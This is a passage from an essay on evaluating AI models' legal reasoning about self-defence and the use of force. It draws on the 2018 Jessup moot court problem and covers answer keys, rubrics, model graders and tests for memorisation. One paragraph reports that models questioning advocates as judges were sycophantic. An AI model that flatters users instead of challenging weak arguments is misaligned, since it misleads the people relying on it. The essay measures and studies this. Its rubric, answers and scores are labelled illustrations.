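| Only after an armed attack has occurred | Article 51 says "if an armed attack occurs"; a wider right invites abuse, such as the US invasion of Iraq in 2003 | No |
| Before an attack, but only under the strict *Caroline* test | The "inherent" right in Article 51 is older than the Charter and included this; making states wait for the blow is unreasonable | Very likely not |
| Before an attack, under a less strict test | Some modern practice supports it, such as the US National Security Strategy of 2002; it suits threats like terrorism and nuclear weapons | Plausibly |

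The organisers state these results in three sentences and give few reasons, but the reasons can be inferred from the facts of the Problem. Under the first theory, the fact that Anduchenca had not attacked decides the case by itself.

The *Caroline* test is hard for Rukaruku to meet because it had plenty of time to deliberate. The Covfefe was sunk eight weeks after the general's announcement and four weeks after the resolution. The prime minister said he had consulted his senior military staff before giving the order. Anduchenca had described the Ibra as a deterrent and had not announced an attack on anyone.

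A looser test helps Rukaruku because it gives more weight to the size of the danger and less to its timing. The missiles could reach every country in the region, the submarine was hidden, and Anduchenca had refused to discuss giving it up. But a looser test has no agreed wording, so "plausibly" is about as definite as an answer can be.

### Necessity and proportionality, incident by incident

A state that establishes an armed attack must still show that its force was necessary and proportionate. ILSA defines necessity as having reasonably exhausted peaceful means. Its example is *Oil Platforms*, where the ICJ noted that there was no evidence that the United States had complained to Iran about the platforms before attacking them.

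For the Covfefe, necessity depends on whether Rukaruku had another way to cut off the submarine's supplies or bring it to the surface. Anduchenca says it would have withdrawn the ship if Rukaruku had announced that it intended to attack. It also points out that Rukaruku found the Ibra just eight days later. Rukaruku answers that on 6 June it could not find the submarine, that diplomacy had failed, and that the Covfefe had ignored its radio calls. The facts in the Problem also allow it to argue that the loss of supplies may have driven the Ibra back towards the coast, where the navy found it.

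The organisers give Anduchenca only one argument against the capture of the Ibra, that the submarine posed no threat to international peace. This is hard to maintain because the Security Council had already called it an "unacceptable threat" to the region. A stronger argument would be that Rukaruku, after finding the submarine, could have followed it or demanded its surrender before firing. Rukaruku's case is simply that other states had protested and Anduchenca had replied that it would never give up its nuclear weapons.

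In the memorandum, proportionality could mean that force must be proportionate either to the armed attack that provoked it or to the harm it prevents. Only the second meaning makes sense here, since there had been no attack. Rukaruku argues that both operations did far less harm than a nuclear strike would have. Anduchenca again replies that the Ibra was no threat. ILSA discusses the proportionality of the two incidents together, although the sinking killed 17 people and at best made the submarine easier to find, whereas the capture removed the weapons with no recorded deaths.

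The memorandum then discusses the jus in bello, where necessity and proportionality have different meanings than in the jus ad bellum. Judges should ask speakers to explain the difference, and a model that confuses the two bodies of law has made a plain error.

### A key that doesn't choose a theory

The three theories and their results make a conditional answer key, which lists the conclusion that follows under each rival reading of the law without choosing between the readings. An ordinary key would need a single answer on whether Rukaruku acted in lawful self-defence. Half the lawyers who read that answer might reject it, and a model would gain or lose marks depending on whether it agreed with the key's author.

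With a conditional key, graders who disagree about the law can still agree about an answer. Suppose that one grader thinks self-defence always requires a prior attack and another accepts the looser test. Both can see that the following sentence is wrong: "Under the *Caroline* test, Rukaruku acted lawfully because nuclear weapons are so destructive." It names one test and applies another. Both can also see that an answer has failed if it finds no attack and concludes that no theory could help Rukaruku. The grader checks whether the conclusion follows from the theory and the facts, and doesn't need to decide which theory is correct. (A grader can also check whether the conclusion changes when an altered version of the Problem changes the decisive fact.)

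Authorisation has to come first in the key, because the theories of self-defence decide the case only if the resolution did not authorise force. If it did, and the force was necessary and proportionate, Rukaruku doesn't need Article 51.

Graders should not treat "very likely not" and "plausibly" as exact values. If a model argues carefully that the capture satisfied the *Caroline* test, it has taken the less likely side, but graders should read the argument before deducting the point.

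The key is also now on ILSA's website. ILSA had promised to keep it confidential only until the international rounds ended in April 2018. A model may therefore have memorised all three results, but it can't have learned from the memorandum why Rukaruku would fail the *Caroline* test, because the organisers don't explain it there. A grader should give credit for a result only if the answer supports it with facts.

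### What the organisers treated as settled

Rukaruku could also deny that it needed an exception by arguing, as Mirva did in the 1985 Problem, that Article 2(4) forbids only force against a state's "territorial integrity or political independence". Both operations took place outside Anduchenca's territory and territorial sea. ILSA rules this argument out, writing that it is widely accepted that the phrase does not narrow the ban on force. If a speaker for Rukaruku tries it anyway, the judge should say they are not convinced and ask the speaker to move on.

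The 1985 bench memorandum presented Mirva's version of the argument without any such warning. Rukaruku's facts suit the argument better, because Mirva had bombed a plant inside Icbam. So a student who made the argument well could expect to get credit in 1985 but to be cut short in 2018.

The wording of Article 2(4) didn't change in the meantime. Part of the difference may come from the documents' dates, since the 2018 organisers cite a 2012 commentary on the Charter that their predecessors could not have used. Another part may come from who wrote them. Feinrider and Jimenez had expected Mirva to borrow the narrow reading from Israel's defenders, and one of the 1985 Problem's authors had contributed to that debate. ILSA lists Peter Tzeng as the author of the 2018 Problem, but the memorandum's title page names nobody. The documents don't show how much of the change came from the law and how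 much from their authors.

The 2018 key treats anticipatory self-defence as an open question but the meaning of Article 2(4) as settled. That probably reflects majority opinion, but competent lawyers can still dispute a widely accepted reading. A model trained on the older literature might lose marks for an argument that was part of the expected answer in an earlier key.

An evaluator can reduce this problem by recording the version of the key and the date and authority for every point it treats as settled. The copy on the website is version 2.2, dated 9 March 2018, and ILSA told judges to expect new versions as the season progressed. A model should lose no marks if it mentions the narrow reading, notes that most lawyers reject it and does not discuss it further, since a sensible lawyer might do the same.

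### A ten-point rubric and two invented answers

The memorandum's analysis is easy to turn into a marking scheme for a written test, although the memorandum does not include one. The rubric below is for a model asked to write a neutral opinion on whether Rukaruku's two operations were lawful under the jus ad bellum. The rubric and both answers are illustrations, and the answers do not come from a trial of any model.

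**Answer A (illustration)**

> Both of Rukaruku's operations were uses of force, which Article 2(4) prohibits unless the Security Council authorises them or the state acts in self-defence. Resolution 3790 does not contain the words "all necessary means", which the Council uses to authorise force. On a strict reading, Article 51 allows self-defence only after an armed attack, so Rukaruku had no such right because Anduchenca had not attacked it. Some lawyers accept anticipatory self-defence under the *Caroline* test, which requires an instant and overwhelming necessity, and some states have claimed a broader right of pre-emption. The ICJ has never resolved this debate. Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate, as the Court held in *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms*. Rukaruku's conduct was probably unlawful, although a broader view of self-defence might justify it.

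**Answer B (illustration)**

> Both operations were uses of force, so Rukaruku needs an exception to the ban on force. Resolution 3790 does not permit "all necessary means", but the Council can authorise force without using that phrase. If it did, capturing the Ibra was commensurate with the danger, while sinking an unarmed ship full of food and bedding probably was not. If it did not, Rukaruku must rely on self-defence, although Anduchenca had not attacked it and lawyers disagree about whether a state may act first. If an attack must come first, both operations were unlawful. They were very likely unlawful under the *Caroline* test too, because Rukaruku had known about the submarine for eight weeks and Anduchenca had announced no attack. On a looser test Rukaruku has a plausible case, since the missiles could reach the whole region and nobody knew where the submarine was. Even then, the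 sinking is hard to call necessary, because Rukaruku could have told Anduchenca to recall the ship. The capture is easier to defend, because Anduchenca had said that it would never give up its weapons. It also removed the nuclear danger without any recorded deaths, whereas the sinking killed 17 people and removed no weapons. Article 51 protects self-defence only until the Council has taken the necessary measures, and the Council had acted on the Ibra a month earlier.

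| One point if the answer ... | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. treats both operations as uses of force that need an exception | 1 | 1 |
| 2. notes that the usual wording is missing and that this is not decisive | 0 | 1 |
| 3. compares paragraph 4 with the earlier resolutions | 0 | 0 |
| 4. applies "commensurate" to each operation separately | 0 | 1 |
| 5. notes that Rukaruku acted first and that the law on this is disputed | 1 | 1 |
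| 6. gives the result if an attack must come first, with a supporting fact | 1 | 1 |
| 7. gives the result under the *Caroline* test, with a supporting fact | 0 | 1 |
| 8. gives the result under a looser test, with a supporting fact | 0 | 1 |
| 9. applies necessity to each operation, using the facts | 0 | 1 |
| 10. applies proportionality to each operation, using the facts | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **3** | **9** |

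Answer A makes few false statements about the law and cites more judgments than Answer B. It loses most of its points by describing tests without applying them. For example, it defines the *Caroline* test correctly but never says whether Rukaruku passed it. It earns its only point for a theory on item 6, where a single fact is enough to score.

The scores depend as much on how strictly the grader reads the rubric as on what the rubric contains. If the grader gave a point whenever an answer mentioned an item's topic, Answer A would gain points for items 2, 7, 8, 9 and 10 and finish with eight, against nine for Answer B. The scores would then barely distinguish reciting the law from applying it.

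The same choice comes up in other work on moot courts. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had models question advocates as justices of the US Supreme Court. No single question is the correct one to ask at a given moment, so the researchers checked how many of the legal issues from the real hearing the models' questions covered. They took 30 sections of hearing transcripts, had one model list the issues in each, and had another check the questions against the list. They measured coverage broadly, counting an issue if the questions touched any aspect of it, and narrowly, counting it only if they covered every part.

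The coverage measure also didn't reveal other faults. The models covered a high share of the real issues, and human readers often found their questions realistic, but the questions had little variety and the models were sycophantic. The researchers tested for sycophancy by having advocates do things that a real judge would challenge, such as suddenly arguing for the other side. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a simpler evaluation would not have detected these problems. A score on the ten-point rubric has the same limitation, because it can't show whether a model would defend its conclusion under questioning.

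### Can a model do the grading?

Marking thousands of answers by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers often have another model do it. The most relevant evidence on whether this works for law comes from *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 340 exams at the University of Zurich's law faculty. Of its 7,537 questions, 2,841 require written answers and come with a reference answer. One of the courses covers the use of force and humanitarian law.

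Two of the researchers with doctoral-level legal training wrote marking instructions for AI judges and revised them in a pilot study. The instructions require the judges to follow the structure of the professor's answer and to penalise errors such as invented citations. Three models (GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3) mark each answer, and the lowest mark counts. This stops a model from inflating the score of an answer that it or a related model wrote.

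To check this judge, three legal experts independently marked 50 randomly chosen answers from 0 to 10. The experts agreed reasonably well but far from perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.70 and an average difference of 1.95 points between their marks. Fan and colleagues then left out one expert at a time and checked whether the judge or that expert came closer to the average of the other two. The judge came closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers.

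On this evidence, the model judge can stand in for the other two experts at least as well as a third expert could. Its marks could still be wrong, because the experts themselves were almost two points apart. If graders of the Rukaruku answers differed by as much, a one-point gap between two models would mean little, but the gap between Answer A and Answer B would still be clear.

The benchmark distinguishes strong models from weak ones. GPT-5 had the highest average score on the written questions, 70.20, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 67.40, while the small Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.00. Stronger models have come out since, so these numbers are more useful as a check on the grading than as a measure of what models can do now.

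Fan and colleagues also found that model and human marks differed most on answers where the humans disagreed most with one another. This is a concern for the law on force, which has many such questions. A conditional key should help, because it replaces one disputed judgement ("is this a good answer?") with several smaller checks, such as whether the answer connects the *Caroline* test to the eight weeks that Rukaruku waited. Graders would probably agree more often on those checks, but an evaluator would need to have people mark a sample with the rubric to find out.

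### Sound arguments that earn no points

Answer B's last argument, that the Council's action on the Ibra had already ended any right of self-defence, earned no marks. ILSA's memorandum quotes Article 51 but leaves out the clause about the Council, so the rubric doesn't include the argument. It is still a serious one. Rukaruku would have to reply that a resolution is not enough while the submarine is still at sea. It could also say that it doesn't need self-defence if the resolution did authorise force.

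The organisers knew that their guide was incomplete. They told judges not to be surprised by arguments and authorities that it doesn't discuss, and called such arguments "perfectly appropriate". A human judge can follow that advice, but a rubric built from the guide treats its contents as a complete list, so a model judge that follows the rubric closely will ignore anything not on it.

The Problem contains material for several more arguments of this kind:

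- *The general's order.* After the Covfefe sank, General Tovarish told his forces to respond "in any way necessary". By 14 June, Rukaruku therefore had a better claim that an attack was imminent than it had on 6 June. Anduchenca would reply that Rukaruku had caused the emergency by attacking first. The memorandum gives a single result for both operations under each theory, so it leaves no room for this difference.
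- *The report to the Council.* ILSA states in the clarifications to the Problem that Rukaruku reported both operations immediately and invoked Article 51 as well as the resolution. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ treated the lack of such a report as a sign that a state might not itself have believed it was acting in self-defence. Rukaruku can turn that reasoning to its advantage. Anduchenca can answer that the prime minister mentioned only the resolution when he explained the sinking on television.
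- *One word in paragraph 4.* The five real resolutions refer to "the specific circumstances", while paragraph 4 refers to "their specific circumstances", meaning those of the states that act. Rukaruku could argue that a state within range of the missiles may do more than a distant one. The organisers misquote the phrase with "the" at one point, and they give neither side this argument.
- *A real resolution with both phrases.* Resolution 1973 on Libya permits "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and only "commensurate" measures for inspecting ships. Anduchenca could argue that the Council knows the difference and chose the weaker phrase for the Ibra.

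One solution is to have the grader list every argument that matches no item in the rubric and pass the list to an expert, who checks whether each argument fits the stipulated facts, cites authorities that exist, and could affect the result. The evaluator then adds the arguments that pass to the rubric and marks all the answers again, so that every model can earn the points. The evaluator should cap the points an answer can gain this way, or models will do well by listing every argument they can think of.

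These extra arguments are worth the expert's time because a model can't have copied them from the memorandum. It may have copied them from a student's memorial, though, so the evaluator should compare them with the published pleadings before counting them as the model's own reasoning.

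## Changing the names and the facts: how to tell reasoning from recall

An evaluator can catch copied wording by comparing a model's answer with the published pleadings, but this comparison will miss a memorized conclusion put into new words. To look for this kind of recall, an evaluator can ask the model to continue the text of a problem, ask it which real conflict the problem resembles, compare its results on problems from before and after its training cut-off, or change a name or a fact and see whether the answer changes. The last check is the most informative because it tests whether the answer depends on the facts in the file. The others mostly show what the model could have memorized.

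### Asking the model to continue the text

In a continuation test, the evaluator gives the model the first half of a passage and compares what it writes with the real second half. The passage should contain details that nobody could guess, as the 2018 Problem's account of the attack on the Covfefe does. If the model writes that the warships fired 12 missiles, that four of them hit, and that seven of the dead worked for a navy contractor, it has almost certainly trained on the Problem or on a summary of it. The model could guess that the ship sank, because missile attacks on ships often end that way.

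Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, used this test on military scenarios they had built from real wars. They gave models the beginning of each scenario and checked whether the continuations overlapped heavily with the standard historical records. For open models, they added a statistical test based on the probability the model assigns to each word. The idea is that a text from the training data contains fewer words to which the model gives a very low probability. They could not run this test on closed models, which do not provide the detailed probabilities it needs. They discarded every scenario that failed either test.

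A close match shows that the text, or something very like it, was in the training data. Running the test on the bench memorandum as well as the Problem is useful because a model that can recite the memorandum has seen the expected arguments. A failure to match is much weaker evidence that the text was absent, because models learn from many texts they can't reproduce word for word, and developers train them not to reproduce long passages. The test also can't detect whether the model has seen commentary on the source conflict, which may share no sentences with the Problem.

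### Asking which real conflict the problem resembles

An evaluator can ask the model whether the facts resemble a real event. The evaluator should ask this in a separate conversation, after the model has answered the legal question, so that asking doesn't suggest the comparison.

For the 1985 Problem, any well-informed model should name Israel's strike on the Iraqi reactor. For the 2018 Problem, a model might name China's seizure of an American underwater drone in December 2016, which resembles Anduchenca's capture of the Egart. That comparison is reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether Rukaruku could lawfully sink a supply ship. In both cases, the answer shows that the model recognised a similar real event, but not whether this affected its conclusion.

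If the model names no event, that is also weak evidence, because what a model mentions can differ from what its answer depends on. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) showed this for legal authorities in *Cited but Not Consulted*. They required seven open-weight models to name the authority behind each verdict, and the models named the correct one in 66.7 to 100 percent of their answers. They then kept the facts fixed and asked about a different authority. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. A model should probably find a breach of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, but not of Article 3, which forbids torture and inhuman treatment.

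When Sadhu and colleagues made this swap in 30 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the verdict changed between 31.0 and 58.6 percent of the time, depending on the model. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct, because the same facts can breach both articles or neither. The samples are small, and the models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, are much weaker than the best available. But if a model's mention of a treaty article is a poor guide to whether its verdict depends on that article, its mention of a war is unlikely to be a better guide to whether the verdict depends on that war.

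### Comparing problems from before and after the cut-off

If a model does well on problems from before its training cut-off and badly on later ones of the same difficulty, memory is a likely explanation.

Many legal tests don't allow this comparison because they lack dates. *NitiBench+* (2026) audits 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions, and only 10 give the full date of every item. Moot court problems, by contrast, each belong to a season and have a known release date.

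The harder requirement is that the old and new problems be equally difficult. ILSA's scores can't be used to compare the difficulty of Problems from different years, because an average memorial gets 75 points in any year. One solution is to have a group of lawyers answer both problems. If they do equally well on both and the model does much worse on the new one, difficulty is not a good explanation for the model's lower score. But since the latest Jessup Problems are not about force, the evaluator would probably have to write the new ones, which would then differ from the old ones in authorship and style as well as date.

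Even with a clear result, the model may be recalling commentary on the source conflict, unless that conflict also began after the cut-off. The model must not have web search during the test, since it could then find material published after the cut-off.

### Changing only the names

Paired variants avoid the question of difficulty because the two versions differ in only one name or fact. The method predates today's models. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules, such as addition in base 9, and found that it did much worse than under the usual rules. In the same year, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme wrote artificial statutes that GPT-3 could not have seen and found that it made mistakes on simple questions about them. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues varied the names and numbers in school mathematics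 problems and found that changing the numbers hurt accuracy more than changing the names. Researchers still use these designs, and several recent studies apply them to law.

*Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment on American case law that changed only the names. Models read a passage from a judgment and chose the option that correctly stated the holding (the court's ruling on a point of law). The researchers had a model replace every citation in the passage with an invented one, which changed about 10 percent of a typical prompt and had little effect on the quality of the answers. The paper treats this as some evidence against memorisation, but not conclusive evidence. That caution is sensible, because a model could still have recognised the rest of the passage.

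Sadhu and colleagues ran a similar experiment for a different purpose. They replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe", left the rest of the passage alone, and found that the chosen holding changed in 0 to 21.7 percent of cases. They count this stability against the models because it suggests that the answer doesn't depend on the authority the model names. The same result would reassure someone worried about contamination, because a model that works from the passage doesn't need to know the case's name.

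Because the same number can be read in opposite ways, the evaluator has to write down before running the test whether the answer should change. Stable answers after renaming are also not enough to show that a model is reasoning, since a model that calls every use of force unlawful will pass every names-only test.

### Changing a fact or a rule that matters

A proper test therefore needs both changes that should alter the answer and changes that should not. In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) built 8,000 altered criminal law cases with both kinds of change. Changing a defendant's intent or the amount stolen should change which statutes apply, while changing the defendant's gender or adding an irrelevant expert opinion should not.

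GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 out of 1 on whether its answer changed when it should have, and 0.69 on whether the resulting statutes were correct. It did far worse when the researchers added material meant to mislead it, such as fake authorities or instructions to reach a certain verdict. Its list of statutes then stayed the same in only about 6 percent of cases.

Neither result transfers directly to moot court problems. Chen and colleagues define the first score in their main text so that any change in the answer counts, which means a model could earn credit for changing a correct answer to a wrong one. The second result comes from deliberate attacks, which are much harsher than renaming a state. The researchers are also promoting their own system, LexGuard, which adds a logic checker to GPT-5.2. It scores higher on both tests, but it kept its answer under attack in only 26 percent of cases.

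In *LawShift*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the law instead of the facts. They divided statutes into components, such as who commits an offence, what they do and in what state of mind, and made 31 types of amendment to them. A newly amended statute often has no reliable answer key, so they checked whether the judgment differed from the one under the old statute in the way the amendment required, rather than whether it was correct in itself.

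This method suits the law on force for the same reason a conditional answer key does: graders need not agree on whether a strike was lawful. The five models that Han and colleagues tested were reliable when the correct outcome stayed the same but struggled when it changed. All five did better when an amendment was explicit than when the same change was implicit in the wording, which suggests that they may have relied on matching keywords.

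A test designed only to detect recall will miss keyword matching, which isn't legal reasoning either. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) describes another shortcut. Models did well on one task about overruled precedents because an earlier case can't overrule a later one, so they could rely on dates without following the judgments. An evaluator who writes variants has to check whether a similar shortcut would produce the expected answers.

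A model may also change its verdict because a sentence is worded differently, even if the meaning is the same. Sadhu and colleagues measured this by paraphrasing the question in their human rights cases while keeping the facts and the article the same, and between 13.8 and 23.3 percent of verdicts changed. Without that baseline, an evaluator who renamed two states and saw one answer in six change might blame recall for what was only sensitivity to wording.

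### Why a model may know a rule and still not use it

Evidence from Chinese civil cases suggests that when a model gives the old answer to a changed problem, it often does understand the law that makes the change important.

China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. A court deciding a dispute in 2023 may still have to apply the older law if the relevant events took place before the change. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 judgments from 2022 to 2024 and tested nine models on samples, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompts included the facts and the claims but not the court's reasoning, and the models had to identify the right version of the applicable provisions.

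All nine models scored above 0.70 when the new Code governed the case and below 0.25 when the older law did. The old-law and new-law cases were different disputes, not paired variants, so differences between the cases could explain some of the gap. But most of each model's errors, between 69 and 94 percent, came from applying the new Code where the older law governed.

The models knew the rules. They were right 88 to 100 percent of the time when asked directly which statute a provision came from, and all scored above 80 percent on questions about when each version applies. More reasoning effort rarely helped, but a short reminder to consider the timing of events and whether the law was retroactive helped much more, although it gave neither the rule nor the answer. With the reminder, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases rose from about 0.14 to about 0.50, and GPT-5.4's score at its highest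 effort rose from 0.24 to 0.42. Claude Opus 4.6 gained less and stayed below 0.14.

The models that Huang and colleagues tested preferred the newer law, but those in *LawShift* seem to have done the opposite. According to *TW-LegalBench* (2026), they fell back on outdated law from their training data. Both results make sense if models tend to use whichever law is most familiar. The amendments in *LawShift* were new to the models, but the Chinese Civil Code had been in force for years and must have appeared in a lot of text. This explanation is a guess, since neither study tested it.

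It helps to run each changed version of a moot court problem twice, once as it stands and once with a neutral reminder such as "check who used force first, and when". If the reminder corrects the answer, the model had the knowledge but didn't apply it. This failure would still be serious in a legal adviser, but it differs from lacking knowledge of what an armed attack is.

### Six altered versions of the 2018 Problem

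Writing a good variant takes care because facts in a legal dispute depend on one another. *PROSE* (2026) gives instructions for writing pairs of criminal cases in which one defendant is guilty and the other innocent. The writer changes a single element of the offence, replaces any sentence that would contradict the change, keeps all other material facts, and adds no new people or harm. If the defendant committed the offence several times, the change must cover every occasion, or the defendant is still guilty.

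The 2018 Problem has two incidents, the sinking of the Covfefe and the capture of the Ibra, so the last instruction needs adapting. If a variant changes the facts of only one incident, the answer on the other can serve as a control. A model that revises both answers has failed to identify which one the change affects.

In the original problem, Rukaruku's plea of self-defence fails if the law requires an attack to have happened first, very likely fails under the *Caroline* test, and is plausible under a looser test. It is doubtful whether Resolution 3790 authorised force. The variants below are illustrations that nobody has run on a model.

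| Change to the Problem | What should change in the answer | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Both states, both vessels, the general and the resolution get new names or numbers | Nothing | Everything |
| 2. Paragraph 4 permits "all necessary means" to neutralise the submarine | The resolution now very probably authorises force, so Rukaruku may not need self-defence | The results under the three theories; the doubt about whether sinking the supply ship was necessary |
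| 3. Paragraph 4 permits states "to board, disable or sink the submarine" | The resolution now covers the operation against the Ibra, although the usual phrase is missing | The doubt about whether it covers the Covfefe |
| 4. On 5 June, the Ibra torpedoes a Rukarukan warship, kills 30 sailors and escapes | An armed attack has occurred, so the lack of a prior attack no longer defeats self-defence under any theory; necessity and proportionality become decisive | The reading of paragraph 4 |
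| 5. On 14 June, the Ibra fires on the six warships before they fire | Rukaruku has a better claim to self-defence for the capture, but only if the Ibra was not itself acting in lawful self-defence | The result for the Covfefe |
| 6. All 17 people on the Covfefe are civilians, but the cargo and the navy's control of the ship are the same | The sinking is harder to defend as proportionate or "commensurate", and it raises more questions under the jus in bello | Whether Rukaruku could act before an attack; everything about the Ibra |

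Variants 2 and 3 together test for keyword matching. Any model trained on the subject will recognise the phrase "all necessary means" in variant 2. Variant 3 permits force just as clearly for the submarine but contains no familiar formula. A model that changes its answer for variant 2 but not for variant 3 has probably reacted to the phrase. The evaluator can rewrite paragraph 4 freely because Resolution 3790 is invented. Rewriting Article 51 would instead require the model to reason about law that no state has accepted.

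The Ibra fires first in both variant 4 and variant 5, but the date changes the legal analysis. On 5 June, Rukaruku had not yet used force, so the torpedo attack is the first use of force. In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ did not rule out that the mining of a single warship could amount to an armed attack, and the 30 deaths make it easier to argue that the torpedo attack was one. By 14 June, Rukaruku had already sunk a ship and killed 17 people. If that was an unlawful armed attack, Anduchenca may have had the right to defend itself, and a state can't plead self-defence against lawful self-defence. Rukaruku would answer that eight days had passed and that the Ibra's shots were retaliation. A model that follows the rule "whoever fires first is in the wrong" will treat the two variants alike.

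Variant 6, in which the sinking kills seventeen civilians, tests for a different mistake. Whether a state may act before an attack depends on the threat it faces. The civilian deaths matter for proportionality and for the rules on how states must fight, but they don't affect that question. Because they make the sinking look worse, a model may treat them as proof that Rukaruku had no right of self-defence.

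The evaluator should give the model each version in a new conversation. To prevent the model from comparing the alternatives, *LLMs on Trial* (2025) did this with real court judgments in which the researchers had changed one fact about the case or the parties. The evaluator should also run each version several times, because a model's answer may vary between runs.

### A worked example with invented numbers

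Suppose that an evaluator has 100 real disputes about force and writes three versions of each. The first uses the real names. The second has the same facts with invented names. The third has invented names and one changed fact that reverses the conclusion. Every question tells the model which theory of self-defence to apply, so each version has one expected conclusion. Three imaginary models get the following numbers right:

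| | Real names | Same facts, renamed | Renamed, with one decisive change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 88 | 86 |
| Model B | 90 | 63 | 61 |
| Model C | 90 | 88 | 40 |

On the real disputes the models look identical, which is why a test on real wars alone would be of little use here.

Model A's results are what one would expect from a model that applies the rules to the facts. The two-point drop after renaming means nothing by itself, but the totals don't show how many answers changed. If ten answers went from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right, the score would fall from 90 to 88 although 18 answers had changed. To find out whether the new names caused those changes, the evaluator needs to reword the original disputes without renaming anyone and count how many answers change. If the number is also about 18, the new names have had no visible effect.

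Model B's score falls 27 points when the real names are removed and hardly any further when a fact is also changed, so its answers to the real disputes depended partly on who the parties were. The names may have led it to draw on published verdicts, background facts that the file omitted, or an opinion about one of the countries. A score of about 60 is probably a better estimate of how well it applies the law to a file.

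Renaming hardly affects Model C, so someone who changed only the names would conclude that it was not contaminated. Changing the fact then lowers its score by 48 points. Its mistakes matter more than the total. Suppose that 54 of its 60 wrong answers on the changed disputes give the conclusion that was right before the change. Model C may have recognised the real war behind the invented names and repeated the verdict on it, or it may have read carelessly and missed the new fact.

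The evaluator can test whether carelessness or recall is the better explanation by making the same kind of change to disputes that have no source conflict, such as the part of the 2018 Problem on force. If Model C updates its answers there, recall is the better explanation. If it fails there as well, it has general trouble identifying what matters, and a reminder may show whether it can do better.

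The three scores can't show that a model reasons as a lawyer does. Model A might have learned a shortcut that happens to work for all 100 changes. This becomes less likely as the changes become more varied.

### Recall or bias about a country?

Model B's drop is the hardest of these results to interpret. Suppose that the model cannot recall any legal opinion on a certain air strike, but its training data have biased it against the state that carried out the strike. It finds the strike unlawful under the state's real name and lawful under an invented one. If "unlawful" was the expected answer, its score falls after renaming, just as it would if the model had recalled a verdict. Bias can also make a score rise after renaming, if it had led the model to the wrong answer under the real name.

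Military simulations give some evidence on how much such labels matter, though some use real states and others invented ones. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) uses six invented states, with names such as Oceana and Eastland, and places them in real regions. Every simulation began with the same surprise attack by Oceana on Eastland. The only change was the sentence that set the conflict in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played all six states in ten simulations per region, making 90 simulations of 14 turns each. The study measured which targets the models chose, so it concerns the jus in bello and not the jus ad bellum.

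Region did not significantly affect how often the models attacked purely civilian targets such as hospitals. The choice of model mattered more, with Llama 3.1 averaging 3.47 such strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 2.5 0.90. A few regional differences appeared for targets with both civilian and military uses, such as power plants and railway stations. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini 2.5 attacked these targets 1.82 times as often in the Middle East and 1.56 times as often in Eastern Europe, and Llama 3.1 attacked them 1.48 times as often in Eastern Europe.

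This is weak evidence that regional bias is small. Ten simulations per model and region can miss a moderate effect, and Drinkall says a robust assessment would need more. The models are also no longer current. The design leaves out the most likely cause of bias, because a model may respond no differently to the words "Middle East" and still treat Iran and Israel differently. Drinkall chose invented states to keep expectations about real ones out of the results, and suggests tests with named countries as a next step. The scenario isn't wholly new even with invented names, since Drinkall modelled the opening attack partly on a published series of war games about Taiwan.

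*WARBENCH* takes the opposite approach, using real conflicts but leaving the states unnamed. Li and colleagues wrote 136 scenarios from wars since 1945. They replaced countries with labels such as "Nation A", places with descriptions of the terrain, and weapons with general categories. For very large wars they used one limited engagement, such as the Handan campaign of 1945 in the Chinese civil war. Leaving out the names removes the most direct trigger for an opinion about a country. But the terrain, the balance of forces and the order of events are still those of a real battle, and a model might recognise them. Their check for recalled text reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because a model could have been trained on accounts of the battle that share no wording with the records used for comparison.

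A benchmark with only the unnamed version also can't measure bias, because it has no named version for comparison. Even comparing both versions of a real conflict doesn't separate recall from bias, because the real name cues both the published verdicts and the state's reputation.

An evaluator can separate them by putting real names on invented facts. The evaluator could give Rukaruku and Anduchenca the names of two real countries and then switch the names, so that each country owns the submarine in one version and captures it in the other. The evaluator should choose countries whose real history doesn't contradict the decisive facts, and tell the model to rely only on what the file states. Anduchenca never joined the NPT, for example, so if North Korea took its place, the model might respond that North Korea did join and later announced its withdrawal.

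If the model calls the capture lawful when one country carries it out and unlawful when the other does, and the difference is larger than rewording alone produces, the model either is biased about the two countries or tends to bring in facts about them from outside the file. It can't have taken the verdicts from commentary on the capture, because no such capture ever took place. The evaluator can check the written answers for outside facts. If there are none, bias is the better explanation, and it could also account for some of Model B's drop.

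## AI-written pleadings entered in the Jessup competition

A model tested on rewritten old Problems may have already read the originals. A model that enters the Jessup during the season works on a Problem only a few months old, while the official answers are still confidential, and human judges mark its work along with the students'. Damien Charlotin of HEC Paris and Niccolò Ridi of King's College London ran such a trial with two models, and the AI-written memorials did well. However, the trial is only weak evidence of how well models reason about the law on force, because its Problem was almost certainly about other subjects and the judges were marking advocacy.

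### Ten memorials and judges who did not know

According to the abstract reprinted in International Law Reporter's *Charlotin & Ridi* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 wrote ten complete memorials with minimal human intervention. With the organisers' consent, the researchers added them to the pool of submissions, and judges marked them without knowing where they came from.

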